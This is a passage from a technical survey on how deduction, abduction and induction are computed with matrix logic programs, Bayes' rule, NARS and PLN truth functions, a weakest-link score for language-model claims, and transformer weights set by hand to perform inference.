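3. The transposed matrix replaces "no power" with "fuse blown". Both sets now consist entirely of hypotheses, and the algorithm stops.

The algorithm returns two explanations: the fuse has blown, or the bulb has failed and the radio is broken. Both are minimal because neither contains an unnecessary hypothesis. Most people would prefer the single fault, but the algorithm does not rank the explanations.

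If some hypotheses are incompatible, the algorithm also has to check each candidate by running the original matrix forwards to see whether a contradiction follows. So abduction here includes deduction as a subroutine. Nguyen found no efficient way to list minimal hitting sets with vectors, so the algorithm converts the vectors to ordinary sets for that search.

### Why explanations are hard to find

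Deciding whether an observation has an explanation is NP-complete. This means that we can check a proposed explanation quickly, here by forward chaining, and that a fast method for finding explanations would give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. No known algorithm solves all such problems in polynomial time.

Nguyen cites a proof that translates satisfiability, the first problem proved NP-complete, into abduction. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to variables makes every clause in a list true. The clauses might be "$a$ or $b$" and "not $a$ or $c$". One translation uses two hypotheses for each variable, "$a$ is true" and "$a$ is false", with a constraint that they can't both hold. Each clause becomes a statement that follows from any hypothesis that satisfies it. The observation to explain is that every clause is satisfied.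 An explanation is a consistent choice of truth values that satisfies every clause, so a method that always found explanations quickly would also solve satisfiability quickly.

The difficulty in this argument comes from the constraints. Without them, one can assume every hypothesis at once and run forward chaining. If the observation doesn't follow, it has no explanation. If it does, dropping unnecessary hypotheses one at a time leaves a minimal explanation, though which one depends on the order of dropping. Listing all minimal explanations can still take a very long time because there may be so many, and finding the explanation with the fewest hypotheses is NP-hard even without constraints.

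None of the 497 test problems in Nguyen's experiments has constraints, and the task was to list every minimal explanation. Failure analyses of real equipment supplied 213 of the problems, and the other 284 were artificial. The main competing methods were the assumption-based truth maintenance system (ATMS), which is a diagnosis method from 1986, and HS-DAG with QuickXplain, which builds a graph of hitting sets. Each method had 20 minutes per problem on a single processor core. The table gives the number of problems solved and the total time spent on them.

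| Problems | Sparse matrix method | ATMS | HS-DAG with QuickXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, first set (166) | 166 in 5.9 s | 166 in 5.2 s | 166 in 50 s |
| Artificial, second set (118) | 117 in 63 s | 118 in 598 s | 117 in 18 s |
| Real equipment (213) | 213 in 78 s | 213 in 250 s | 202 in 28 s |

The matrix method was competitive throughout, and when Nguyen enlarged the equipment problems fourfold, it was the only method that solved all 213 in time. The only problem in the table that it failed to solve has 58,520 minimal explanations, and the working matrix grew to more than 1.6 million columns. It is less clear how much of the speed comes from matrices. On one equipment problem, with the same matrix multiplications in both runs, the program took about 25 minutes with a simple search for hitting sets and less than 4 seconds with PySAT, a toolkit built on satisfiability solvers.

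### Explanations as columns and relations as unknowns

*Tensor-Based Abduction in Horn Propositional Programs* (Aspis, Broda and Russo, 2018) handles alternative explanations by representing the program as a stack of matrices, one for each rule. Each matrix replaces its rule's conclusion with the rule's conditions, and one extra matrix leaves everything unchanged. Multiplying a candidate explanation by the stack produces a column for each way of going one step further back. The algorithm then tests each column by forward chaining and deletes duplicates and columns that lead to a contradiction.

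Suppose the rules are "$g$ if $q$ and $r$" and "$q$ if $t$", and $t$ is impossible. Starting from $g$, the first multiplication gives the columns {$g$} and {$q$, $r$}. The second adds {$t$, $r$}, which the consistency test removes, and the process stops. Aspis and colleagues prove that the final columns include every minimal explanation, though they may also include non-minimal ones.

This replaces the separate search with more multiplication, but the number of alternatives can still grow exponentially. In principle there can be a column for every subset of the statements, $2^N$ for $N$ statements. The stack for a program with 7,000 statements and 7,000 rules, roughly the size of the largest of Nguyen's 497 problems before any enlargement, would also need 343 billion entries, nearly all of them zeros. Nguyen suggests merging the "and" rules into one matrix to reduce the size. Aspis and colleagues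 report no timings.

Sato, Inoue and Sakama (2018), in *Abducing Relations in Continuous Spaces*, solve for a whole table of facts at once. In their example, people have the nationality of the country where their place of residence is located. Given who lives where ($L$) and everyone's nationality ($N$), the problem is to find which places are in which countries ($X$), so that $N = LX$ once every positive count becomes 1. An exact solution would mean choosing true or false for every pair of entities. With 10,000 entities that is 100 million unknowns, which Sato, Inoue and Sakama considered out of reach for satisfiability solvers. They drop the threshold and minimise

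$$\lVert N - LX \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert X \rVert^2$$

where the double bars with the square stand for the sum of the squared entries. The first term measures how badly $X$ fits and the second is a penalty on its size. The solution has a formula, $X = (L^T L + \lambda I)^{-1} L^T N$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, and as $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero it becomes the pseudo-inverse solution. The entries of $X$ are fractions, so the program tries 50 thresholds and keeps the one whose 0s and 1s best reproduce $N$.

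Researchers tested abduction on random networks of 10,000 points by generating two relations, combining them into a third, and then trying to recover the second from the other two. The abduced relation reproduced the third with an F-measure (where 1 is a perfect match) between 0.947 and 1, after about 27 minutes of computing per network.

The method could reproduce all the observations without recovering the true relation. In the sparsest network, the original second relation had 1,041 links. The abduced one had 107 and still reproduced the observations without error, because most of the original links had no effect on the combined relation. Sato, Inoue and Sakama count the smaller relation as an advantage for large databases. It is an advantage for summarizing the data, but the abduced relation missed about nine-tenths of the original links.

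### Solving for the rule

For a linear equation, induction is abduction with the matrices swapped. If the columns of $X$ are cases and the columns of $Y$ are their results, then $Y = MX$ is the same equation as $Y^T = X^T M^T$, where the unknown rule $M^T$ takes the position that the unknown case $X$ has in abduction. The two modes therefore have the same algebraic form, and Salimi and colleagues' three questions couldn't distinguish them either. In practice, induction has more unknowns. A program with 100 statements has a case vector with 100 entries but a program matrix with 10,000, so induction usually needs many examples.

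The simplest method is least squares, which chooses the matrix with the smallest total squared error. A transformer can carry out this calculation on the examples in its prompt. Suppose the rule is "wet if rain or sprinkler" and a learner sees all four combinations of rain and sprinkler with the correct results. The program matrix should have the row (1, 1), but least squares gives (⅔, ⅔), because (1, 1) predicts 2 when both are on, which counts as an error. With the usual threshold of 1, the lawn is now wet only when rain and sprinkler are both on, so least squares has produced the rule for "and" from perfect data about "or". From perfect data about "and", it gives (⅓, ⅓), which predicts that the lawn is never wet.

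Lowering the threshold to ½ fixes both cases. But no single row can express a pair of rules such as "$p$ if $q$ and $r$" and "$p$ if $s$ and $t$", whatever the threshold. A general method needs a row for each rule and has to take the threshold into account during learning.

Inoue, Ribeiro and Sakama (2014), in *Learning from Interpretation Transition*, gave the task its general form. Given pairs $(I, J)$, where $J$ is the set of statements that one step of forward chaining derives from $I$, the task is to find a program that produces every $J$ from its $I$. Antić (2026), in *Set-like operations on propositional logic programs*, writes the step as a product, $J = PI$, where $P$ is the program. This equation cannot be solved for $P$ by dividing by $I$, because the product lacks the necessary properties. Applying "$a$ if $b$ and $c$" to the facts $b$ and $c$ together gives $a$, while applying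 it to each separately gives nothing, so the product does not distribute over sums. The product is also not associative in general, and multiplying both sides by an inverse to isolate $P$ requires associativity.

Nguyen's thesis left a matrix method for induction to future work, but one already existed. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from interpretation transition using differentiable logic programming semantics*, had adapted the program matrix for gradient descent, which improves a set of numbers by repeatedly changing each one slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A hard threshold gives gradient descent nothing to work with, because a slight change to the weights almost never changes a 0 into a 1. They replace it with a smooth curve,

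$$\phi(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma (x - 1)}}$$

which is Domingos's temperature function centred on 1 instead of 0, with $\gamma$ in place of $1/T$. A larger $\gamma$ brings the curve closer to the real threshold but makes training harder. They also replace "or" with a smooth formula, $1 - (1 - x_1)(1 - x_2)\cdots$, which is 1 if any of the inputs is 1.

Training has two stages. The first estimates how many statements matter for each conclusion. The second gives every possible rule for that conclusion its own row and learns the weights, with a penalty that pushes each row towards a total of 1. The program then discards the small entries and reads the rules from those that remain. A weak point is the number of rows, which has to allow for the largest set of rules in which none makes another redundant. That takes 6 rows for 4 relevant statements and 184,756 for 20.

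Gao and colleagues tested the matrix method on models of gene regulation, in which each gene is on or off and its next state depends on the others. For a model of the cell cycle in fission yeast, the accuracy of the learned rules levelled off once the training data included about 45 per cent of the transitions. An earlier neural method was slightly more accurate on this model and on a mammalian one. On the two larger models, the earlier method and a purely symbolic learner exceeded the five-hour limit, while the matrix method finished in time.

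Gao, Inoue and colleagues (2022), in *Learning First-Order Rules with Differentiable Logic Program Semantics*, extended the approach to rules with variables, such as the rule that $x$ is $y$'s grandparent if $x$ is a parent of some $z$ who is a parent of $y$. Fitting the data is not enough here, so they also penalize rules that leave out a variable from the conclusion and rules in which an additional variable, like $z$, occurs only once and so connects nothing. They treat every fact missing from the data as false. These are sensible preferences about what a rule should look like, but they come from the designers, not the equation.

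In *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (2025), the learned rules match the rules that generated the data, even when a rule has four conditions, some of them negated. *Differentiable Rule Induction from Raw Sequence Inputs* (2026) uses the same kind of matrix, with one row for each of the rules that share a conclusion, to learn from raw sequences instead of ready-made true-or-false statements.

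### What more data can settle

More observations can narrow down the candidates. In *Differentiable Logic Programming for Distant Supervision*, Takemura and Inoue (2024) train a neural network to read handwritten digits without labels for the individual images. Each training example consists of two images and the sum of their digits, and a fixed matrix encodes the rules of addition. This is repeated abduction, with a known rule (addition), a known result (the sum) and an unknown case (the two digits). A sum of 5 has six explanations, from 0 + 5 to 5 + 0, but a consistent reading of the digits has to give the right sum for every pair. The method matched or exceeded the accuracy of systems that call a separate logic solver, and it took less time to train.

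The network can still learn to misread digits if the data are too uniform. If 2s and 3s appeared only with each other, it could read every 2 as a 1 and every 3 as a 4 and never get a sum wrong. The sums alone couldn't reveal the error, because both readings satisfy the equation. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut, and *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) applies matrix-encoded rules to the problem.

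One step of deduction is therefore a matrix product, while abduction uses a transposed product or a least-squares solution, and induction fits a matrix. Abduction and induction also require searching through candidates and choosing one. Every method here takes its criterion for choosing from outside the algebra, whether that is the smallest sum of squares, the fewest unnecessary hypotheses or the designers' idea of a well-formed rule. In the household example, whether to check the fuse first depends on how often fuses blow and how often a bulb and a radio fail together. Bayes' rule can use those frequencies to rank the two explanations, but the program matrix does not contain the frequencies.

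## Formulas for the strength of a conclusion

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis $h$ in the light of some evidence $e$:

$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e)}, \qquad P(e) = \sum_{h'} P(e \mid h')\,P(h')$$

The prior, $P(h)$, is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence is considered. The likelihood, $P(e \mid h)$, is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The posterior, $P(h \mid e)$, is the resulting probability of the hypothesis given the evidence.

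In the household example, suppose that on any evening the probability is 1 in 1,000 that the fuse blows, 1 in 200 that the bulb fails and 1 in 500 that the radio breaks. The lamp and the radio are certain to be off if the fuse has blown or if both the bulb and the radio have failed, so the likelihoods are equal and only the priors affect which explanation is more probable. If the bulb and the radio fail independently, both fail on the same evening once in 100,000 evenings, and a blown fuse is 100 times as probable. But if a power surge destroys both on one evening in 2,000, a blown fuse is only about twice as probable.

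### The beans with probabilities

The sum for $P(e)$ runs forwards, from cases to results. If every bean in the bag is white, the probability of a white handful given that bag is 1. If the handful certainly came from that bag, that case has probability 1 and every other case has probability 0, so the sum is 1 and the inference is a deduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* similarly describes inductive logic as an extension of deductive logic to inferences that are less than certain.

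For abduction, suppose there are ten large bags. One contains only white beans, and half the beans in each of the other nine are white. Three white beans lie on the table, and each bag is equally likely to be their source.

| | The white bag | The nine mixed bags together |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Likelihood of three white beans | 1 | 1/8 |
| Prior × likelihood | 0.1 | 0.1125 |
| Posterior | 0.47 | 0.53 |

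The white bag is eight times as probable as any other single bag, so it is the best explanation, but the beans probably came from one of the other bags. With five white beans, the white bag's posterior probability rises to 0.78.

For induction, someone picks one of the ten bags at random and draws three white beans from it. The source of the beans is now known, and the uncertainty is about the rule that every bean in this bag is white. The same calculation as before gives the rule a probability of 0.47. The next bean is more likely than that to be white, with a probability of 0.47 + 0.53 × ½, or about 0.74, because a mixed bag could also supply a white bean. A single black bean would reduce the probability of the rule to 0.

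Abduction and induction share a form in probability as well as in matrix algebra. In *Learning, Bayesian Probability, Graphical Models, and Abduction*, Poole (1998) treats Bayes' rule as the basis of much induction and as a mechanism for abduction. Poole's slides on the same material list diagnosis, which goes from symptoms to diseases, beside learning, which goes from data to a model. Both reverse a model that runs from causes to effects.

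### Counting evidence instead of setting priors

Pei Wang designed the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) for situations where knowledge is too scarce to justify a prior. Each statement in it carries two numbers, which Wang (2010), in *Non-Axiomatic Logic (NAL) Specification*, defines by amounts of evidence. If $w^+$ is the amount of positive evidence and $w$ the total, then

$$\text{frequency } f = \frac{w^+}{w}, \qquad \text{confidence } c = \frac{w}{w + k}$$

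where $k$ is a positive constant. For "ravens are black", as *NARS as an AGI* explains, black ravens are positive evidence, ravens of other colours are negative evidence, and everything else is irrelevant. With $k = 1$, four black ravens give a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.8. A hundred black ravens leave the frequency at 1 and raise the confidence to 0.99.

A truth function calculates the two numbers for a conclusion from those of its premises. Here are Wang's functions, with the premises relabelled in Peirce's terms:

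| Reasoning mode | Frequency | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | $f_{\text{rule}}\, f_{\text{case}}$ | $f_{\text{rule}}\, c_{\text{rule}}\, f_{\text{case}}\, c_{\text{case}}$ |
| Abduction | $f_{\text{result}}$ | $\dfrac{w}{w+k}$, with $w = f_{\text{rule}}\, c_{\text{rule}}\, c_{\text{result}}$ |
| Induction | $f_{\text{result}}$ | $\dfrac{w}{w+k}$, with $w = f_{\text{case}}\, c_{\text{case}}\, c_{\text{result}}$ |

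In *NAL-Examples*, Wang (2012) applies deduction, abduction and induction to premises that all have a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9. The results imply that $k = 1$.

| Reasoning mode | Premises | Conclusion | Frequency | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Birds are animals. Robins are birds. | Robins are animals. | 1 | 0.81 |
| Abduction | Birds are animals. Robins are animals. | Robins are birds. | 1 | 0.45 |
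| Induction | Robins are birds. Robins are animals. | Birds are animals. | 1 | 0.45 |

The product 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 occurs in every row. In deduction, this product is the confidence. In abduction and induction, it is an amount of evidence, and the confidence is 0.81/1.81, or about 0.45.

Abduction and induction cannot give as much confidence as deduction because their premises supply at most one piece of evidence. In the abduction, being an animal is one property that birds have. If robins share it, that is evidence that robins are birds, and if they lack it, that is evidence against. The amount of positive evidence is $f_{\text{rule}}\, c_{\text{rule}}\, f_{\text{result}}\, c_{\text{result}}$. The negative amount has $1 - f_{\text{result}}$ in place of $f_{\text{result}}$, so the two add up to the $w$ in the table. In the induction, robins are one example of a bird that is an animal. *A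 General Theory of Intelligence* points out that a single property or example can never count for more than 1, so the confidence only approaches 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 even when the premises are certain. In deduction, it approaches 1.

More evidence can raise the confidence of an induction above that of a deduction. Wang's revision rule adds the amounts of evidence for the same statement if they come from separate sources. If the system repeats the induction with swans, the total evidence is 1.62 and the confidence rises to 0.62. With six species, the confidence reaches 0.83, which is higher than the deduction's 0.81. To avoid counting evidence twice, the system keeps a record of the inputs behind each statement. The record has a maximum length, so Wang accepts that the system will sometimes miss an overlap.

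A conclusion with a frequency of 1 is not necessarily certain, or even probable. "Birds are animals" and "salmon are animals" give "salmon are birds" the same numbers as the conclusion about robins. *A Unified Model of Reasoning and Learning* (Wang, 2021) defends such inferences as truth-preserving in the special sense that the premises support the conclusion to the extent its numbers indicate. The system can correct the mistake by adding evidence against it, such as the wings that birds have and salmon lack. Until then, it cannot take into account that most animals are not birds.

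### Adding the base rates

Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), a system by Ben Goertzel and colleagues that took its inspiration from NARS, includes this information. It gives each term a probability, such as the proportion of things that are birds. The strength $s_{AB}$ of "A is B" is the probability that an A is also a B. For deduction from "A is B" and "B is C", the book *Probabilistic Logic Networks* gives

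$$s_{AC} = s_{AB}\, s_{BC} + (1 - s_{AB})\,\frac{s_C - s_B\, s_{BC}}{1 - s_B}$$

The first term covers the As that are Bs. The second covers the remaining As, and its fraction is the proportion of Cs among things that are not Bs. For abduction and induction, the book first reverses one premise with Bayes' rule, $s_{BA} = s_{AB}\, s_A / s_B$, and then applies the deduction formula.

Take a collection of 1,000 things that includes 500 animals, of which 50 are birds, of which 10 are robins, and give every premise a strength of 1:

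- Deduction gives "robins are animals" a strength of 1.
- Abduction reverses "birds are animals" into "animals are birds", with a strength of 50/500 = 0.1. Robins are animals, so "robins are birds" also gets 0.1.
- Induction reverses "robins are birds" into "birds are robins", with a strength of 10/50 = 0.2. That fifth of the birds are certainly animals. The formula assumes that the rest are animals as often as non-robins in general, about 49 per cent of the time, and the total is about 0.6.

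The abduction would give salmon the same 0.1, which is right for an animal about which nothing else is known. But someone has to supply the proportions, which depend on the context. Goertzel (2024) notes in *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence* that "cat" is more probable than "hydrogen atom" in everyday life but less probable in cosmic physics.

Goertzel also argues that when the term probabilities are very uncertain, the two systems give nearly the same product of strength (or frequency) and confidence. In Goertzel's examples, the products are 0.302 in both systems for deduction, 0.302 in PLN and 0.301 in NARS for induction, and 0.084 in PLN and 0.118 in NARS for abduction. However, the agreement depends on the deduction formula and the value of $k$. Wang's specification has a different NARS deduction formula, which would give 0.127 for the same premises. The induction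 example sets $k$ to 0.5, and with $k = 1$, as in Wang's examples, the NARS product falls to 0.201.

### A weakest-link rule for language models

These systems attach numbers to statements in a formal language. Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Structured Abductive-Deductive-Inductive Reasoning for LLMs via Algebraic Invariants*, attach them to claims that a language model writes in ordinary prose. Their software runs alongside the model and makes each claim pass through three stages:

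1. Abduction: the model proposes hypotheses, whose reliability can be at most 0.35.
2. Deduction: an external check looks for contradictions with accepted claims. A hypothesis that passes can reach 0.75.
3. Induction: experiments or other observations test the hypothesis, and success raises the limit to 1.

In their example, a model suggests that a document retrieval system would be more accurate if it could read 32,000 tokens at once instead of 4,000. The check reveals an earlier finding that accuracy stops improving beyond 16,000. The hypothesis is then narrowed to questions that require several documents, and a benchmark confirms it only for those questions.

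The names fit Peirce's 1878 scheme loosely. The second stage checks that a hypothesis is consistent with what is known, but deduction requires that it follow from what is known. The third stage tests a rule that the model has already generated, whereas Peirce's induction arrives at the rule.

The central constraint is the weakest-link bound, which means that no conclusion can be more reliable than its least reliable premise. Gilda and Gilda take it from possibilistic logic, a logic of graded certainty, and normally apply it by giving the conclusion the minimum of the premises' scores. One of their examples is the argument that a lock inside the programming language Python prevents true parallelism (0.95), so threads cannot speed up heavy computation (0.85), so all Python programs should use multiple processes (0.40). The last step overgeneralises. The minimum gives the argument 0.40, while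 an average would give it 0.73 and hide the bad step.

The bound is a sensible limit on how much support an argument provides, but it does not hold for the probability that the conclusion is true. If three beans came from the white bag with probability 0.9 and otherwise from a mixed bag, the probability that all three are white is 0.9 + 0.1 × ⅛, or about 0.91, which is higher than the 0.9 probability of the case.

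The minimum can also be far too high. If an argument needs ten independent premises, each with probability 0.9, the probability that all ten are true is only about 0.35, but the minimum is 0.9. Gilda and Gilda acknowledge that multiplication also satisfies the bound and suits independent evidence.

The bound also conflicts with letting evidence accumulate. *NARS as an AGI* explains that Wang's revision rule gives a merged statement higher confidence than either of the statements that went into it, which a minimum can never do. Gilda and Gilda's extended version combines quality reviews with the formula $1 - (1 - a)(1 - b)$, so two reviews at 0.6 together score 0.84. This version keeps the bound between different kinds of evidence but not among the reviews, although they describe it as preserving the bound.

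Gilda and Gilda prove that the minimum satisfies their five algebraic conditions, including the bound. They also ran 100 property tests and 16 fuzz tests on their code, each with more than 100,000 randomly generated cases, to check that it obeys the conditions and handles awkward inputs. These tests show that the software calculates the scores as intended, but not that claims scoring 0.75 are true more often than claims scoring 0.35. Gilda and Gilda say that the limits are uncalibrated defaults.

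The evidence that the method improves a model's reasoning is much weaker. The paper reports fewer execution errors in preliminary trials with OpenAI's GPT-4o on machine-learning engineering tasks, but gives no figures. It leaves tests on logic benchmarks to future work, and whether the bound can be used to train a model is an open question.

### Where the numbers and hypotheses come from

A correct formula can give almost any answer, depending on the prior. Suppose a bag holds 1,000 beans, and every number of white beans from 0 to 1,000 is equally probable before any are drawn. After three white beans, the probability that the next bean is white is 0.8, close to the 0.74 in the earlier example. But the probability that all the beans are white is 4/1,001, or about 0.004, which is less than a hundredth of the earlier 0.47.

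Wang's functions don't need priors, but they do need a value for $k$. Wang calls $k$ a "personality parameter" and thinks it is hard, perhaps impossible, to say which value is best. With $k = 9$, a single certain example would give a rule a confidence of 0.1 instead of 0.5.

Both systems also assume independence. If penguins are birds and 90 per cent of birds fly, PLN gives "penguins fly" a strength of 0.9, and Wang's deduction rule gives it a frequency of 0.9. The PLN formula assumes that, among birds, being a penguin does not change the probability of flying. Wang's rule multiplies the input frequencies, which is how the specification extends "and" from 0s and 1s to fractions when the inputs are independent. Goertzel suspects that NARS relies on hidden assumptions of this kind.

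The PLN book suggests replacing the assumed value with the measured one when the dependence is known. It also reports a case where assuming independence worked well on average. A formula based on that assumption estimated the number of sentences in a collection of newspaper articles from the co-occurrence of a few hundred triples of words. The estimate was within 20,000 of the true figure of about 650,000.

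None of these formulas generates new hypotheses. Bayes' rule divides probability among the hypotheses on a list, so a hypothesis missing from the list gets no probability, however well it would explain the evidence. Wang's abduction connects two terms that are already in the premises, so a version of Frankfurt's objection to Peirce applies to it. The PLN book uses its formulas to test scientific hypotheses and leaves generating them to a process that is at least partly "non-inferential". Gilda and Gilda use the language model to generate hypotheses. Models can do this in simple cases. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) reports high accuracy on puzzles with a shallow hierarchy of concepts and a single hypothesis to find.

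*From Efficiency to Adaptivity* describes abduction in language models as sampling from $p_\theta(H \mid O)$, the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to a hypothesis $H$ after reading an observation $O$. This has the form of the posterior in Bayes' rule, but the model may never compute it from a prior and a likelihood, because no step in a forward pass has to multiply the two. The model's probabilities are also for wordings, so the probability of a single explanation is divided between phrases such as "the fuse has blown" and "a blown fuse".

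A formula describes a model's reasoning only if the model's own arithmetic carries it out. A model that answered 0.47 to the beans problem might have memorized the number from a textbook. Gilda and Gilda's software would give the Python argument 0.40 whether a language model or a person had written it, as long as the steps had the same scores. A transformer can carry out this kind of formula, since researchers can set its weights by hand so that it performs belief propagation, a method of updating probabilities across a network of connected statements.

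## Transformer weights set by hand to carry out inference

A proof by construction specifies every weight in a transformer and shows that the resulting model performs an inference on every problem of a certain kind. This establishes that a transformer can express the inference. Because someone chose each weight for a purpose, we also know what every number in the activations represents. The proof does not show whether training would ever find those weights.

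Researchers have constructed transformer weights by hand for deduction, abduction and induction, though complexity theory limits what any such construction can do. Negative results apply to trained models more directly than positive ones, because training cannot produce weights for an inference that no setting of the weights can perform.

### Forward chaining, one step per layer

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, built forward chaining into BERT, a transformer Google released in 2018 in which every token can attend to every other, including later ones. Each problem has 5 to 30 statements such as "Alice is happy", a list of facts, rules with one to three conditions, and a question about whether a given statement follows.

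The first layer turns the text into vectors. The token at the end of each rule gets four blocks of 64 numbers, three for the conditions and one for the conclusion. In each block, 63 numbers hold a signature that identifies the statement, and the last holds its truth value. The signatures are random vectors of length 1, redrawn until every pair has a dot product below 0.5. Three adjustments give all the rules the same shape:

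- A rule with fewer than three conditions gets extra conditions that are always true.
- A fact becomes a rule whose conditions are always true.
- Every statement that appears as a condition also becomes the conclusion of a dummy rule whose condition is always false.

The dummy rules are there because attention weights always add up to 1, so without them a condition that matched no conclusion would take its value from unrelated conclusions.

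Each later layer carries out one step of forward chaining. Attention first looks up whether each condition has been established. The layer has three attention heads, which are separate attention calculations running side by side, one for each condition. The query is the condition's signature followed by ¼. The key is the signature and truth value of a rule's conclusion, multiplied by a large constant $\beta$. Their dot product depends on how well the two match:

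| Conclusion | Score |
|---|---|
| The same statement, true | $1.25\beta$ |
| The same statement, false | $\beta$ |
| A different statement | below $0.75\beta$ |

Softmax puts nearly all the weight on the conclusion with the highest score, and the head copies that conclusion's truth value to the condition. If several rules share a conclusion and only one of them has established it, the true copy outscores the false ones, as "or" requires. If two rules have established it, they share the weight, and the average of 1 and 1 is 1, so this version of "or" avoids Boole's problem with 1 + 1.

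The feed-forward layer then applies each rule. It adds the three conditions' values to get a total $z$ and gives the conclusion the value

$$10\,[\mathrm{ReLU}(z - 2.3) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z - 2.4)]$$

which is 0 for totals up to 2.3 and 1 for totals of 2.4 or more. This is "and" for three conditions. Take the earlier rules "$p$ if $q$ and $r$" and "$q$ if $s$", with the facts $r$ and $s$. In the first step, the total is about 3 for the second rule (from $s$ and two fillers) but only about 2 for the first (from $r$ and one filler), so $q$ becomes true and $p$ does not. In the next step $q$ counts too, and $p$ becomes true. The program matrix needed the same two steps.

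A program matrix encodes the rules, so each new set of rules needs a new matrix, whereas BERT's weights stay the same for every problem because the rules are in the prompt. The counterpart of the program matrix is the table of attention weights, which the model calculates for each problem. Researchers looking for this procedure in a trained model should expect to find a general mechanism for matching conditions with conclusions, not specific rules about Alice.

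### Why softmax leaves an error

Softmax gives every token some weight, since $e^s$ is never 0, so the value that a head looks up is an average that includes a little of every unrelated conclusion. Zhang and colleagues calculate that $\beta > 300 \ln 10$ (about 691) keeps this value at 0.8 or more for a true condition and at 0.2 or less for a false one. The constants 2.3 and 2.4 fit this guarantee because three true conditions add up to at least 2.4, while two true conditions and a false one add up to at most 2.2. The feed-forward layer turns these totals into exactly 1 and 0, so the error from one layer does not reach the next.

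That value of $\beta$ leaves a wide margin. Attention divides each score by 8 here (the square root of 64), so the gap between the right conclusion and its closest competitor is about 21.6. Even 500 competitors at that distance would together receive only about two ten-millionths of the weight. With $\beta = 100$ the gap would be about 3.1, and the same 500 could receive 96 per cent. The $\beta$ needed in the worst case grows only with the logarithm of the number of tokens, but any fixed value fails on a long enough text.

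With $n$ layers, the construction solves every problem that takes at most $n - 2$ steps. Zhang and colleagues ran it on the 12-layer version of BERT, and it solved all problems of up to ten steps. BERT did not learn this procedure when they trained it on examples. On a longer problem, the construction would still be sound, since it marks a statement as true only when a rule supports it. It would not be complete, because it would answer "false" for true statements it had not yet derived.

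### Regression on the examples in a prompt

For induction, the prompt contains examples and the model has to predict the result of a new case. Both Ekin Akyürek and colleagues and Johannes von Oswald and colleagues published constructions for this in 2022. In *Transformers are Bayesian Networks*, Coppola (2026) describes both as showing that specific weight patterns make a transformer perform gradient descent implicitly. The transformer's weights stay fixed, and the gradient descent improves a second, much smaller model that exists only in the activations.

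Suppose the prompt gives $n$ examples, each with an input vector $x_i$ and a number $y_i$, followed by a new input $x$. The rule behind them is $y = w \cdot x$ for some unknown vector $w$. Gradient descent starts with $w = 0$ and changes it in the direction that most quickly reduces the error

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_i (w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2$$

With a step size of $\eta$, the first step and the prediction that follows from it are

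$$w_1 = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i y_i x_i, \qquad w_1 \cdot x = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x)$$

Linear attention is attention without the softmax. Its output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by the dot product of its key and the query. If the query is $x$, the keys are the $x_i$ and the values are $\eta y_i / n$, the output equals the prediction above. One layer of linear attention can therefore perform one step of gradient descent.

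To take another step, the model replaces each $y_i$ with the part that $w_1$ has not yet explained:

$$y_i \leftarrow y_i - \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_j y_j\,(x_j \cdot x_i)$$

This is linear attention again, and the residual stream performs the subtraction. Each additional layer carries out one more step. But the examples also have to attend to later examples, which BERT allows and most language models do not. Stacking layers in most language models therefore gives a somewhat different calculation.

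Suppose the examples are (1, 0) with result 2 and (0, 1) with result 3. The rule $w = (2, 3)$ fits both, so the answer for (1, 1) should be 5. With $\eta = 1$, one layer predicts 2.5, two layers predict 3.75, and three predict about 4.4.

Akyürek and colleagues also gave a construction for ridge regression, which goes straight to the solution

$$w = (X^T X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^T y$$

where the rows of $X$ are the example inputs. Sato, Inoue and Sakama used the same formula to abduce relations. The transformer builds the inverse matrix by correcting it once for every example, with a fixed number of layers for each correction, and has to keep the whole matrix in its activations.

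With $\lambda = 1$, ridge regression on the two examples above gives $w = (1, 1.5)$. One step of gradient descent gives the same vector, so we couldn't tell which method a model had used from its predictions on new cases. The two methods can give different predictions when the inputs overlap. If the examples are (1, 0) with result 2 and (1, 1) with result 5, the same rule fits, and the right answer for (0, 1) is 3. One step of gradient descent predicts 2.5, and ridge regression predicts 1.6.

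It is also debatable whether the one-layer construction contains a rule. The vector $w_1$ appears in the algebra, but the layer never computes it. Instead, the layer compares the new case with each old one and sums the old results, weighted by similarity. Hume's two inferences about bread, one to all bread and one to the next piece, differ here only in the order of the multiplications. In the ridge construction the model does compute $w$, so a researcher could look for it in the activations.

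Both methods fit a linear rule. With enough steps, gradient descent leads to the least-squares solution, so the construction has the same trouble with "or" that least squares had.

It is doubtful that real language models work like this. In 2023 Lingfeng Shen, Aayush Mishra and Daniel Khashabi compared in-context learning with gradient descent in LLaMA-7B, which Meta had trained on ordinary text. The two reacted differently to the order of the examples and changed the model's output probabilities in different ways. They concluded that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent was still an open hypothesis. They also objected that earlier experiments had used models trained specifically to learn from examples in a prompt, and that the hand-set weights had properties that real models lack. Coppola mentions a rival account by Xie and colleagues, in which in-context learning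 is a form of Bayesian inference. That account describes the statistics of the model's answers across its training data and does not specify any weights.

### Belief propagation from attention and feed-forward layers

Coppola's own construction performs belief propagation, which suits abduction because it can carry evidence back from results to their possible causes. Each yes-or-no statement is a node in a network and holds a belief, the current estimate of its probability. In every round, each node gathers its neighbours' beliefs and combines them. Suppose that two independent pieces of evidence, each taken alone and starting from even odds, would give a statement the probabilities $a$ and $b$. Together they give it the probability $p$, where

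$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \ln\frac{a}{1-a} + \ln\frac{b}{1-b}$$
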